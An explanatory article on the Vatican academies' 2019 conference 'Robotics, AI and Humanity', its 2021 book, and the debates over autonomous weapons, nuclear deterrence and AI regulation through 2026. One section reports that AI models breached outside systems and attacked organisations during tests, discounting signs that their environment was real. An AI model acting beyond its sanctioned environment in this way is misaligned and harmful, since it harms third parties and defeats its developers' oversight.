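# The Vatican academies' 2019 conference "Robotics, AI and Humanity" and its 2021 book

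## The conference, its organizers and the book

"Robotics, AI and Humanity: Science, Ethics and Policy" was a conference on how intelligent machines may affect human society. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, two scholarly bodies of the Holy See, held it in the Vatican on 16 and 17 May 2019. In February 2021 Springer published *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, a 22-chapter volume that grew out of the conference, edited by Joachim von Braun, Margaret Archer, Gregory Reichberg and Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo. Its thirty authors include neuroscientists, economists, roboticists, philosophers and a bishop. They disagree on many points, including whether a machine could ever count as a person.

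### The two academies and their authority

The Academy of Sciences traces its origins to the Accademia dei Lincei, the "academy of lynxes" that the Roman prince Federico Cesi founded in 1603 and that Galileo later joined. The Lincei closed after Cesi's death. Pius IX revived the academy in 1847, and Pius XI refounded it under its present name in 1936. Its eighty members serve for life, according to INTERS's *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002), an entry in an encyclopedia of religion and science. They elect new members for their scientific work and moral standing, regardless of race or religion, and the pope then appoints them. The Holy See pays the academy's expenses, but the academy organizes its own activities. Past members include Niels Bohr, Max Planck and Rita Levi-Montalcini.

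John Paul II founded the Academy of Social Sciences in January 1994, for economics, sociology, law and political science. It has between 20 and 40 members, also of any denomination. The two academies, which both hosted the 2019 conference, differ most in their mandates. The Academy of Social Sciences must pursue its subjects "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church", according to the statutes quoted in EWTN's *Pontifical Academy of Science*. The older academy's mandate is to promote the mathematical, physical and natural sciences and to study the questions about knowledge that they raise, and it does not include Catholic social teaching.

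The two academies provide research and seminars that popes and Holy See offices can consult when they prepare policy (Associated Press, 2020). Neither academy can set Catholic doctrine. That authority, the magisterium, belongs to the pope and the bishops, and popes exercise it through documents such as encyclicals.

An earlier dispute over genetically modified crops had already raised the question of how much official weight an academy conference carries. In May 2009 forty people met at the Academy of Sciences for a study week on transgenic plants and signed a final statement calling for lighter regulation. When the text came out in late 2010, some news agencies reported that the Vatican had endorsed genetically modified food. The Vatican spokesman, Federico Lombardi, corrected them on 1 December in a declaration that VIS (2010), the Vatican's news service, carried in English. Lombardi said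 that the study week's statement had only the academic authority of its signatories, that only seven of the forty were academicians, that nobody had consulted the academy as a body, and that the text was not a position of the Holy See or the magisterium. Sánchez Sorondo, the academy's chancellor and one of the forty, told Catholic News Service the same thing.

Lombardi's ruling concerned one study week, but his reasoning applies to any text that conference participants agree among themselves. Practice has varied. Catholic News Service also reported that the academy released a favourable statement after an earlier meeting on modified crops, in 2004. For May 2019, von Braun and colleagues describe a concluding statement to which the participants contributed, but mention no vote by the members of either academy. A cautious reading is that the statement carries only the authority of its participants,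 and each chapter of the book only that of its authors. The academy does treat both the conference and the book as part of its own record, and cited them as earlier work in the programme of a plenary session on AI and the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity dominates the planet (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 2024).

### Two days in May 2019

The conference met at the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican Gardens where both academies have their headquarters. The organizers' starting point, as Gomes (2019), in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, reported on the opening day, was that researchers had given plenty of attention to robots and AI in single sectors such as medicine, farming or armed conflict. They wanted a fuller picture of how those applications connect and what they might mean for "our shared humanity". Their announcement,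 which FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations, reproduced, set out six topics for the sessions:

- the scientific foundations of AI and robotics, and what drives innovation in them
- relations between persons and robots, with an eye to differences between rich and poor countries, town and countryside, young and old
- engineering and applications in industry and services, with the effects on employment, agriculture, health care and poverty
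- interactions between robots and humans
- the changing character of warfare
- ethical and religious aspects, including identity, and the need for regulation

Rights for robots appeared only under the last heading, and in brackets.

Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs and by then a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), spoke at the conference. VCDNP's notice, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019), summarizes her speech. Kane called for regulation of AI across many domains, including autonomous weapons and the political use of personal data. She also wanted governments and others to agree on common definitions and on "red lines" that no state or non-state actor should cross.

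The villa had hosted two related meetings before. The first, on the power and limits of artificial intelligence, ran on 30 November and 1 December 2016 and ended with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016). The second, on AI and democracy, took place in March 2018. The editors of the 2021 book thank the participants of both meetings and the 2019 conference.

This series is separate from the work of a third body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, though the two are easy to confuse. John Paul II created that academy in February 1994 to study problems of biomedicine and law that bear on the defence of life, and its mandate explicitly ties it to Christian morality and the directives of the magisterium. Eleven weeks before the May conference, it opened an assembly on "Roboethics: Humans, machines and health", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience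 with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019). The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro made an impression on the academy by describing present-day humanity as the last organic generation, with a synthetic one to follow. The academy's president recalled the remark years later in Omnes, a Catholic magazine.

The Rome Call for AI Ethics belongs to the Academy for Life as well. The leaders of Microsoft and IBM signed this charter, a call for an ethical framework for AI, on the last day of the academy's February 2020 assembly. The Catholic Spirit's *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says* lists representatives of the European Parliament and of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization among the other signatories. The May 2019 conference instead produced a statement by scholars and, later, a book.

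### The four editors

Von Braun, an agricultural economist at Bonn University who works on hunger and poverty, had been president of the Academy of Sciences since 2017. Sánchez Sorondo, an Argentine bishop and philosopher, was chancellor of both academies from 1998 until April 2022, when Francis named the Ghanaian cardinal Peter Turkson as his successor. Reichberg is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and writes on the ethics of war.

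Archer, a British sociologist who taught for many years at the University of Warwick, was a leading theorist of critical realism, which holds that social structures are real and have causal powers of their own. Francis appointed her president of the Academy of Social Sciences in April 2014, as Vatican Radio's *Pope Francis appoints Lady Margaret Archer head of Pontifical Academy* (2014) reported. The Bologna economist Stefano Zamagni succeeded her on 27 March 2019, seven weeks before the conference opened, according to GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*, a directory of church offices. Much of the planning presumably fell within Archer's term, which may be why she and not Zamagni is among the editors.

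### The book

Springer published the volume under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may copy, share and adapt it as long as they give credit. The Center for Development Research at Bonn, von Braun's institute, and the Research Council of Norway funded it.

The book opens with a message from Pope Francis, which is the text of his prayer intention for November 2020, the theme he proposed to Catholics for that month. Francis prays that robotics and AI may always serve humankind, and warns that "if technological progress increases inequalities, it is not true progress." He does not mention the conference or the book's chapters, make any claim about what machines are or could become, or endorse any of the chapters' positions on that question.

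The editors' introduction is Chapter 1. The other 21 chapters fall into four parts of very unequal length.

Part I has four chapters on foundations. Wolf Singer, a neuroscientist in Frankfurt, compares how brains and artificial networks process information. The computer scientists Jörg Zimmermann and Armin Cremers work on the mathematics of induction, or drawing rules from examples. The other two chapters are about whether a machine could be conscious. The cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argue that one could be, and the philosopher Markus Gabriel argues that it could not.

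The five chapters of Part II deal with work, farming, services and poverty. The economists Koen De Backer and Timothy DeStefano study how robots change where companies choose to produce. Von Braun and Heike Baumüller, a colleague at Bonn, write about how AI and robotics may affect the poor. Maximo Torero, the chief economist of the Food and Agriculture Organization, writes about food and small farms. Pierre Léna, a French astrophysicist who has long been involved in science teaching, discusses the classroom, and the American law professor Frank Pasquale examines the algorithms used to judge people in finance and insurance.

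Part III has three chapters on war. Bruce Swett, Erin Hahn and Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the American military, describe the state of battlefield robotics. Reichberg and Henrik Syse, another philosopher at the Oslo institute, survey the moral debate. Nobumasa Akiyama, a Japanese specialist in nuclear policy, asks whether AI would stabilize or destabilize nuclear deterrence.

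Part IV is the longest, with nine chapters on how humans and robots are to live together. Sánchez Sorondo argues that a robot can only ever be an instrument. In the next chapter, Archer argues that humans and robots might become friends. Wolfgang Schröder, a philosopher, reviews the legal and ethical literature on rights for robots. Pierpaolo Donati, an Italian sociologist, is more interested in how robots affect relations between people than in what robots are. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist, builds systems that detect and imitate emotion, and the roboticists Aurélie Clodic and Rachid Alami study what a robot needs to carry out a task together with a person. Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist of technology, asks who in the chain of design and production is responsible for a robot. Kane's chapter is on regulation. The last chapter is by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and technology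 investor who once ran Google's business in China.

The contributors were writing about the technology of 2019. Singer's examples of astonishing performance are programs that beat professional Go players, recognize objects, turn verbal commands into actions and steer cars. Von Braun and colleagues thought it "an open question" whether AI services would keep developing quickly in the 2020s. They have, so the book's forecasts need to be read with their 2019 starting point in mind.

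### The concluding statement and the editors' introduction

The participants in the May 2019 conference issued a concluding statement, which the academies posted online with a list of those who took part. The book does not reprint the statement, but in a footnote to Chapter 1 the editors write that the conclusions "in this section partly draw on" it. The footnote is attached to the heading of the chapter's short opening section, which has hardly any conclusions, so the editors may well mean the whole chapter. They also write in their acknowledgements that the volume's "suggestions for action" emerged from the conference, which supports this reading.

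The chapter doesn't mark which sentences come from the statement, and a comparison with older and newer texts shows that several come from elsewhere. The remark that AI may help with some of "our most intractable social, economic, and environmental problems" appears almost word for word in the final statement of the 2016 workshop. So does the warning that its consequences "may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society". The stated aim of giving a fuller picture of the connections between applications repeats the organizers' announcement from before the conference. Other passages date from after the conference. The editors quote Francis's call for an "algorethics", meaning ethical guidelines for the design of algorithms, from his February 2020 address to the Academy for Life. Long stretches of the chapter summarize the contributions to the book.

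Readers can safely attribute the introduction's recommendations, including those on autonomous weapons and taxing robots, to its four editors. The conference participants may have adopted the same recommendations, in the same words or weaker ones, but the introduction alone doesn't establish that. It also doesn't represent the views of all the contributors. The editors write that they designed the volume to bring different positions together, and that the contributors are not unanimous on robot consciousness or personhood.

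An author in the book did not necessarily attend the 2019 conference. The editors thank the participants of the 2016, 2018 and 2019 meetings in a single sentence, so an author could have joined the book through an earlier meeting, or without attending any of them.

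## Whether machines may decide to kill

The book's chapters on war treat AI as a tool. Reichberg and Syse grant that a weapon can operate on its own and even learn, but they hold that it has no self-awareness and sets no goals, so the people who designed, ordered or used it are to blame for any wrong it does. The dispute over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without a human making each decision, is therefore about whether people may hand that decision to a tool.

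### Why armed forces want autonomy

Most military robots in 2019 were remote-controlled. Software could plot a route for an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but a pilot at a ground station decided where it went and when it fired. Swett, Hahn and Llorens (2021) explain why commanders are unhappy with this arrangement. It needs a constant radio link, and advanced militaries now contest the frequencies that carry such links. It is slow, because a person has to see, think and respond while a missile is closing in. A battle can also produce more information than any human team can take in.

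Reichberg and Syse add that every remote-controlled vehicle ties up at least one operator, which makes large swarms impractical. They also say American leaders learned from the Vietnam War that soldiers' deaths do political damage even to a dominant army. But that supports remote-controlled robots as much as autonomous ones, since a remote pilot is already out of danger.

Military writers distinguish three modes of human presence in the "killing loop":

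- **In the loop.** The machine may find a target and propose an attack, but a person must act before it fires. The Reaper works this way.
- **On the loop.** The machine attacks by itself unless a supervisor vetoes it. Swett and colleagues put the Phalanx here, a system that US Navy ships use against incoming missiles and aircraft.
- **Out of the loop.** A person switches the machine on and has no part in what follows. The Israeli Harpy fits this description. It destroys radar installations within a given radius, and nobody picks out the individual radars beforehand.

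These are settings more than types of machine, and one weapon could run in all three. The last two also differ less in practice than their definitions suggest, because a veto is little protection when operators have no time to use it. Navies use Phalanx because people react too slowly, and Swett and colleagues write that Russian air defences in autonomous mode act too fast for their operators to intervene.

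### The case for autonomous weapons

The strongest argument for LAWS comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin argues that fear, rage and hatred drive soldiers to atrocities. A machine has none of these emotions, so with the right programming it would always follow the laws of armed conflict and its rules of engagement. It also has no life to protect, so it could go closer before firing and be sacrificed to spare civilians, risks that soldiers often won't take. And it could disable enemies instead of killing them. A soldier under fire rarely has time to aim at the feet instead of the torso, but a robot could aim precisely and choose the least harmful weapon that would work from a large set.

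The philosopher B. J. Strawser goes further, arguing that armies may have a duty to use unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons if these would significantly reduce death and suffering.

The case for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) depends on what the machines can do, as supporters accept. Swett and colleagues, who work for a laboratory that builds such systems, acknowledged that the machines of 2019 were not capable enough. Computer vision could not reliably tell friend from foe, and an enemy could fool it by altering a few pixels.

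### Four objections of principle

Reichberg and Syse set out four objections that are meant to hold even if engineers solved all those problems, but they give replies only to the two about dignity and military honour.

One argument comes from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, on whom Reichberg has written at length. Nobody on a battlefield can know everything relevant, especially what the enemy will choose to do. Good soldiers cope because they have a rightly ordered will, a settled desire for the good, which draws their attention to what matters morally. The intellect supplies the rule that one must never intentionally harm noncombatants, and the will turns it into "I do not want to harm this person". Aristotle called this combined skill *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. A machine has no will, so it can't have practical wisdom and therefore can't be trusted to replace a soldier.

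Reichberg and Syse admit in a footnote that the premise about machines is not self-evident, but they don't defend it there. The last step is weaker still, because whether a weapon is trustworthy depends at least partly on how it behaves, and armies can test that. Better technology could therefore undermine the conclusion even if the machine still had no will.

Another objection is that Arkin is wrong about emotion. Mercy has led soldiers to refuse wrongful orders and to help enemies whose deaths would have achieved nothing. If a hacker reprogrammed a robot to commit a massacre, the robot would feel no revulsion and have no reason to stop. Reichberg and Syse report the view that it is hard, if not impossible, to imagine a machine overriding its software. That view is now partly out of date, because chatbots routinely refuse some of their users' instructions. But their developers trained them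 to refuse, and someone with full control of a model can train the refusal away, so the worry about a captured, perfectly obedient army remains. It seems, though, that better technology could refute the claim that only a creature with feelings can see when to make an exception.

The objection from dignity applies even to a perfectly accurate machine. Johnson and Axinn, in a 2013 article that Reichberg and Syse discuss, compare a killer robot to a high-tech mousetrap and hold that a human being deserves better than to die in one. This view rests on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even killing in war can respect the enemy as a person, if the killer aims at someone who is knowingly trying to kill in return. A machine can't take part in that relation.

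No technical advance would answer this objection, but it applies equally to high-altitude bombs and roadside mines, which kill just as impersonally and which few people want to ban on that ground. Johnson and Axinn also make an exception for defensive robots that shoot anyone who enters a well-announced zone. Reichberg and Syse reply that combatants who step onto a battlefield know they have entered such a zone, so the exception would allow the very robots the objection is meant to rule out.

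The last of the four objections concerns military honour. On a view that the political theorist Michael Walzer made prominent, soldiers on both sides may kill because each is defending himself against the other, whichever side has the just cause. An army that sends only robots takes no risk and so loses that justification. The objection gets stronger as technology improves, since better robots leave fewer soldiers exposed. Arkin answers that robots might one day fight only robots. Reichberg and Syse doubt it, because the winner's machines would go on to fight people unless both governments had agreed beforehand that the loser of the robot battle would surrender. A better answer, from James Cook, is that armies shouldn't romanticize risk when they can protect their own soldiers. The objection also applies to weapons that aren't autonomous, since the pilot of a Reaper drone thousands of kilometres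 away takes no risk either.

### Consequences, and soldiers who work with AI

Reichberg and Syse list pragmatic arguments separately, and some of these concern engineering problems. Insurgents dress as civilians, and the machines of the time could not tell anger from fear in a face, as people often can. No single programmer understands the millions of lines of code in a large system, so nobody can be sure how it will respond to something new, and one bad response could cause a mass friendly-fire incident. Hackers might also break into the system. Swett and colleagues describe a partial remedy from their own laboratory, a "watchdog" program that runs separately from the robot's AI and takes control if the AI is about to break safety, policy or legal limits. Engineers were using it in development and testing.

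Other arguments on the list would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly. Leaders who expect few casualties on their own side may start more wars. States that fear losing a race may skip safety work. Less scrupulous armies could leave out the ethical programming. Swarms of cheap drones could kill as many civilians as a nuclear bomb, so the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls such weapons "scalable weapons of mass destruction".

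Reichberg and Syse are themselves concerned with the soldiers who will work alongside AI, an arrangement militaries call the "force mix". They think research has neglected this subject. A soldier who gets used to following a system's advice may lose the judgment needed to question it, which they call "de-skilling". They think character will matter more, because soldiers now have to deal with systems whose decisions seem better than a human's. Some ethicists expect it to matter less as machines that follow rules take over more of the fighting. Reichberg and Syse leave for further research which virtues soldiers must keep, how AI will change the part that doubt and remorse play in decisions, and whether a machine that talks can be a trustworthy partner in dialogue.

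### A false alarm, and AI in nuclear deterrence

Engineers who want to build moral rules into a weapon face what philosophers call the frame problem. The machine must identify which facts in a situation matter so that it applies the right rule. For example, a robot ordered to prevent harm to humans might detect someone holding a knife over a wounded fighter, and it would need to recognize that this person is a surgeon.

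Reichberg and Syse illustrate the stakes with a Soviet officer whose screen flashed "launch", a warning that the United States had fired a nuclear missile. The officer suspected a bug and waited. The warning repeated several times, then changed to "missile strike", and the system reported its highest level of confidence. With seconds left, the officer telephoned the operators of ground-based equipment, who had detected nothing. Light reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

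The fault began in perception, but it became a frame problem at the next step, when something had to decide what else was relevant. The officer treated a possible bug and the lack of alerts from the other detectors as evidence. The warning system did not, and its stated confidence did not show whether it had accounted for the relevant evidence. A machine with authority to retaliate would have followed its rule correctly and started a nuclear war.

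Akiyama considers it unimaginable that governments will take humans out of the decision to use nuclear weapons altogether. The chapter is about what happens when leaders rely on AI for intelligence and advice. Nuclear deterrence means threatening retaliation to keep an adversary from attacking. It is stable only while each side believes enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back.

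AI could make this balance more stable. Leaders in a crisis misjudge odds, overrate their control of events and take bigger risks to avoid a loss. A system that lacked those biases and sorted sensor data quickly might prevent an accidental launch. If all nuclear powers had such systems, they could also check one another's compliance with arms control agreements more closely.

But the same sensors could find the mobile launchers and submarines that a state needs for retaliation. If only one side can find them, the other has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. States with small arsenals are most exposed, and might respond by building more warheads, raising their alert level or automating the launch. Akiyama sees a precedent in Russia, which developed low-yield nuclear weapons after the United States displayed its precision bombing in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A state could take such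 steps merely because it believes a rival's AI can find its missiles, and inspectors can't count software the way they count missiles.

Akiyama also doubts that AI is suited to advising leaders in a nuclear crisis, because it optimizes for a goal, while leaders may not know exactly what they want or may change their minds as events unfold. During the Cuban missile crisis, decision makers departed from standard procedure more than once, which may have helped to avert a nuclear exchange. Akiyama concludes that AI mostly amplifies dangers that deterrence already had. The argument is plausible but theoretical, as there is no case yet of AI shaping a real nuclear crisis. In July 2026 the Vatican promoted a Rome declaration in favour of limits on military AI and progress towards nuclear disarmament, according to InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026).

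### Supervision, a ban or a moratorium

The four editors conclude in the introduction that nobody should deploy weapon systems that work in "unsupervised mode". Their reason is that the technology is not good enough, and they don't expect that to change soon. They say humans must remain accountable on every battlefield, including cyberspace, so that courts and commanders can punish violations of the laws of war. They also call for international standards.

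This is narrower than a permanent ban on all LAWS. It rules out weapons with the human out of the loop but permits those with a human on the loop, such as Phalanx. It covers only deployment, so states could go on developing unsupervised weapons. It is also based on what the technology can do, so it could lapse if the technology improved. A permanent ban on all LAWS would cover supervised systems too, and would need one of the objections that would still apply to better technology, such as dignity or the fear of more frequent wars.

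The Holy See has asked for more than the editors did. In 2021 its ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of keeping "meaningful human control over weapon systems", which is close to the editors' position. In June 2024 Pope Francis urged the G7 leaders to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) reports that by August a later ambassador, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, was calling for a legally binding instrument and, until states agree on one, an immediate moratorium on the weapons' development and use.

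Balestrero's reasons are mostly matters of principle. He told UN experts in March 2024 that machines are "objects and not subjects" and can't answer for what they do (Merlo 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*). Sánchez Sorondo's chapter on robots as instruments starts from much the same premise. Reichberg and Syse also see AI as only a tool but present the moral question as open, so the premise alone doesn't settle it.

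### Pope Leo's encyclical and the state of things in 2026

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. As an encyclical, it carries an authority that the 2019 conference and its book never had. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his statement that decisions to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes" and must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". He also demands that investigators be able to trace each decision to someone responsible, and that states agree on an international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. He doesn't reject all military AI, and accepts that it can help to defend civilians.

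Reichberg commented on the text a few days later on the Norwegian Catholic website Katolsk.no (2026). He supports Leo's requirements but says that "control" need not mean continuous human intervention, and he cites air defence as a good use of AI. His view fits the editors' 2021 position. It also shows that Leo's wording is ambiguous, because a supervised system that fires by itself is both an automated process and, in a sense, under human control.

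Reichberg also questions the fear that autonomous weapons will make force too easy to use. He says no country would risk its soldiers to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and he asks what would have happened if AI-enabled weapons had been available. It's a fair challenge to the assumption that less force is always better. But Rwanda's killers moved among their victims, often without uniforms, and his chapter lists that situation among those where machines were likely to fail.

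It is harder to establish how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing use of them, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. Many drones still have a pilot, however. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) make a more limited claim, that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale. Even that is a change from 2019, when Swett and colleagues wrote that fielded systems of this kind had only defensive purposes. Some resistance has come from industry. According to Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto*, the AI company Anthropic ended up in a legal battle with the US military after it opposed the use of its technology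 for lethal autonomous warfare.

Diplomats have been discussing LAWS for well over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Supporters of binding rules hoped to start negotiating them at its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reported that Leo also urged governments on 30 October to move towards a ban. *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (InfoVaticana, 2026) reported that the Holy See's paper for the conference again asked for a moratorium and a treaty, and for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. That prohibition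 would presumably not cover missile defences.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Human Rights Watch counts some 130 states that support a binding instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block one. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

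The United States and China made a looser promise that same month. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's government wrote in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase settles which of the three modes is acceptable, since even the soldier who switches on a Harpy is involved in the decision.

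## Control and regulation of AI, and the response to lost jobs

Outside the chapters on war, the book has little on how people can keep control of AI systems. Most of what it does have is in a short passage of the introduction, where von Braun and colleagues set out what they expect of developers and companies. Much of that passage comes from the academy's 2016 workshop.

### Safety checks, old and new

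The editors write that developers have a responsibility to build trustworthy and controllable robots, which should ideally become a legal obligation. They also want independent design teams to duplicate each other's safety checks. Neither idea is in the workshop's final statement, which the Pontifical Academy of Sciences issued with twenty signatories. These included Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. The editors took three other proposals from the statement, but changed how strongly they put them:

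| Proposal | 2016 statement | 2021 introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety tests before release | "could become a prerequisite" | "should become a prerequisite" |
| Outside civil boards to evaluate all technologies, including military ones | The signatories call for them | "should be considered" |
| Companies' own ethics and safety boards | The signatories welcome the existing ones | Companies should create them |

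The editors are firmer about tests and company boards than about outside boards, the only bodies in the table that companies wouldn't control. This seems at odds with Pope Francis's speech on "algorethics", which they quote soon afterwards. Francis argued that society can't rely on the consciences of researchers and developers alone, and he wanted "intermediate social bodies" to express the ethical concerns of users and educators. The editors don't say who would appoint the outside boards, what would count as passing a test, or what would happen to a company that released a system anyway.

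### Losing control of advanced AI

The 2016 signatories saw no evidence that "a run-away intelligence with a will of its own" was about to emerge. They came closer to today's worries when they warned that the goals people give an AI to optimize may have "inhuman consequences", even if the system does exactly what its designers specified.

Lee is more dismissive. He rejects the predictions of two camps, one that expects superintelligent AI to cure disease and fix the climate, and another, led by Elon Musk, that expects humans to lose control of it. Either outcome would need AI that can handle the full range of tasks a human brain does, which would take several fundamental breakthroughs, each of which might take many decades.

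In their introduction, the editors cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* in connection with robot personhood and for an overview of how AI systems reason from examples. They don't discuss the book's argument that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and that designers should therefore build machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

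That omission looks worse after the summer of 2026. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

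The models in this account were pursuing tasks that people had set, so they did not need wills of their own. The 2016 finding may have been correct, but it directed attention to the wrong danger. Lee's timetable also looks mistaken now. Whether today's models count as general AI depends on the definition, but Lee thought AI could not think creatively, and models have since found original proofs of long-open mathematical problems.

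The breaches also expose a weakness in the editors' main remedy. Their predecessors in 2016 compared safety tests to crash tests for cars, which assumes that the tests themselves are safe and contained, but these models did their damage during tests. A second team that independently checked the set-up might have noticed the misconfiguration, so duplicate checking, which the introduction covers in half a sentence, may be the more useful proposal here.

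### Who is responsible for a robot

So many people help to design, build, sell and use a robot that it can be hard to say who should be responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Van Wynsberghe wants organizations to assign duties before anything goes wrong instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards. She holds that humans, not the robot, must bear these duties, and that a company can act responsibly only if particular employees have particular duties.

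Her method starts with a list of ethical problems that a robot might raise, such as privacy or electronic waste. For each problem, the organization narrows down who is responsible by establishing the type of robot, the stage of its life, where people will use it and how they acquired it. For a surgical robot, the manufacturer is responsible for the choice of materials and for meeting technical standards, the distributor for safe delivery, and the hospital for training its surgeons. How people acquire a robot matters because it affects what they can change. A university that buys a standard robot can't fairly be blamed for the waste the robot creates if nobody sells a greener one, but it becomes responsible for its choice once somebody does.

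Van Wynsberghe concedes that the method doesn't settle whether anyone should build the robot. A babysitting robot could meet every safety standard and still erode the bond between parents and children. She also leaves it to policy makers to decide who would assign the duties and make people carry them out. The 2026 breaches illustrate this second gap. Her method would lead quickly to the developers, because the models were still in testing and nobody else was using them for those tasks, but it gives no one the power to compel a developer to act.

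### Kane on rules that bind and rules that don't

Governments can regulate AI by sector, with separate rules for banks, hospitals or weapons, or adopt general rules that cover it everywhere. Kane thinks regulating by sector is easier, and expects facial recognition to be an early target. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords had similarly called blanket AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and preferred to rely on existing regulators.

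Kane has little faith in companies' promises. Google set up an outside ethics council that lasted barely a week. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group on AI, called its guidelines "ethics washing", a way for industry to put off real rules. Kane, a reserve member of the same group, is less harsh about them. But she argues that a chief executive has no legal obligation to follow an ethics board's advice and will put profit first, and concludes that "government regulation will be needed" to hold companies to account.

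Two pages later, Kane writes that "traditional models of government regulation cannot be applied" to AI. Private companies own the technology, few officials understand it, and it may be obsolete by the time a government has agreed on rules. She then offers 15 recommendations for what to do instead. The main ones are:

- set "red lines", such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments
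- use soft law, meaning codes, standards and guidelines that create expectations but that no one can directly enforce
- spread expertise in AI beyond a few countries, and find a common language for officials and engineers
- compile the guidelines that already exist, and fill the gaps on transparency, accountability and fairness
- learn from aviation, biotechnology and cyber security how to make systems safer
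- fund AI with humanitarian goals

None of the 15 items on the list sets up a regulator or a penalty. Earlier in the chapter, Kane describes a British proposal for an independent body to hold technology companies to account, but the list doesn't include it.

One could reconcile the two positions by treating soft law as a first step that governments later turn into binding law. The Lords committee suggested something like this for its own ethics code. Kane's example is the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 set of AI guidelines. California's legislature endorsed them in a resolution that binds no company, rather than adopting them into statutory law as Kane says, so the example doesn't show soft law becoming binding. Kane also doesn't say what should trigger the change to binding rules, so a company could follow all her advice on soft law and never face the accountability she thinks necessary.

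### The EU's binding rules in late 2026

The EU has since chosen general and binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers to be transparent and to reduce risks. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, Stanciuc reports. The Act bans social scoring, one of Kane's red lines, but does not cover military AI. Kane was reporting on debates already under way in Brussels, so the overlap is not evidence that the Vatican conference influenced the law.

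Unlike the editors' proposal, the Act also does not require an outside civil board to approve a model before its release. It does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and limit their risks.

The breaches have given the Commission its first hard case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission began its inquiry in October by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. In early December it was still assessing their replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The case is hard because the Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. The sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers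 dispute that the law reaches that far.

Kane was too pessimistic about whether governments could pass enforceable rules for AI. Her worry that the technology would outpace them is better supported. The Act's drafters, like the editors, focused on the products companies release, but the most serious known breaches happened before release.

### Robots and the location of factories

The book's most detailed evidence on work concerns factory robots. De Backer and DeStefano, economists at the OECD, begin by noting that earlier studies disagree. Frey and Osborne had estimated that computers might threaten 47% of American jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. Graetz and Michaels, with data on 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, found higher productivity and only marginal effects on hours worked.

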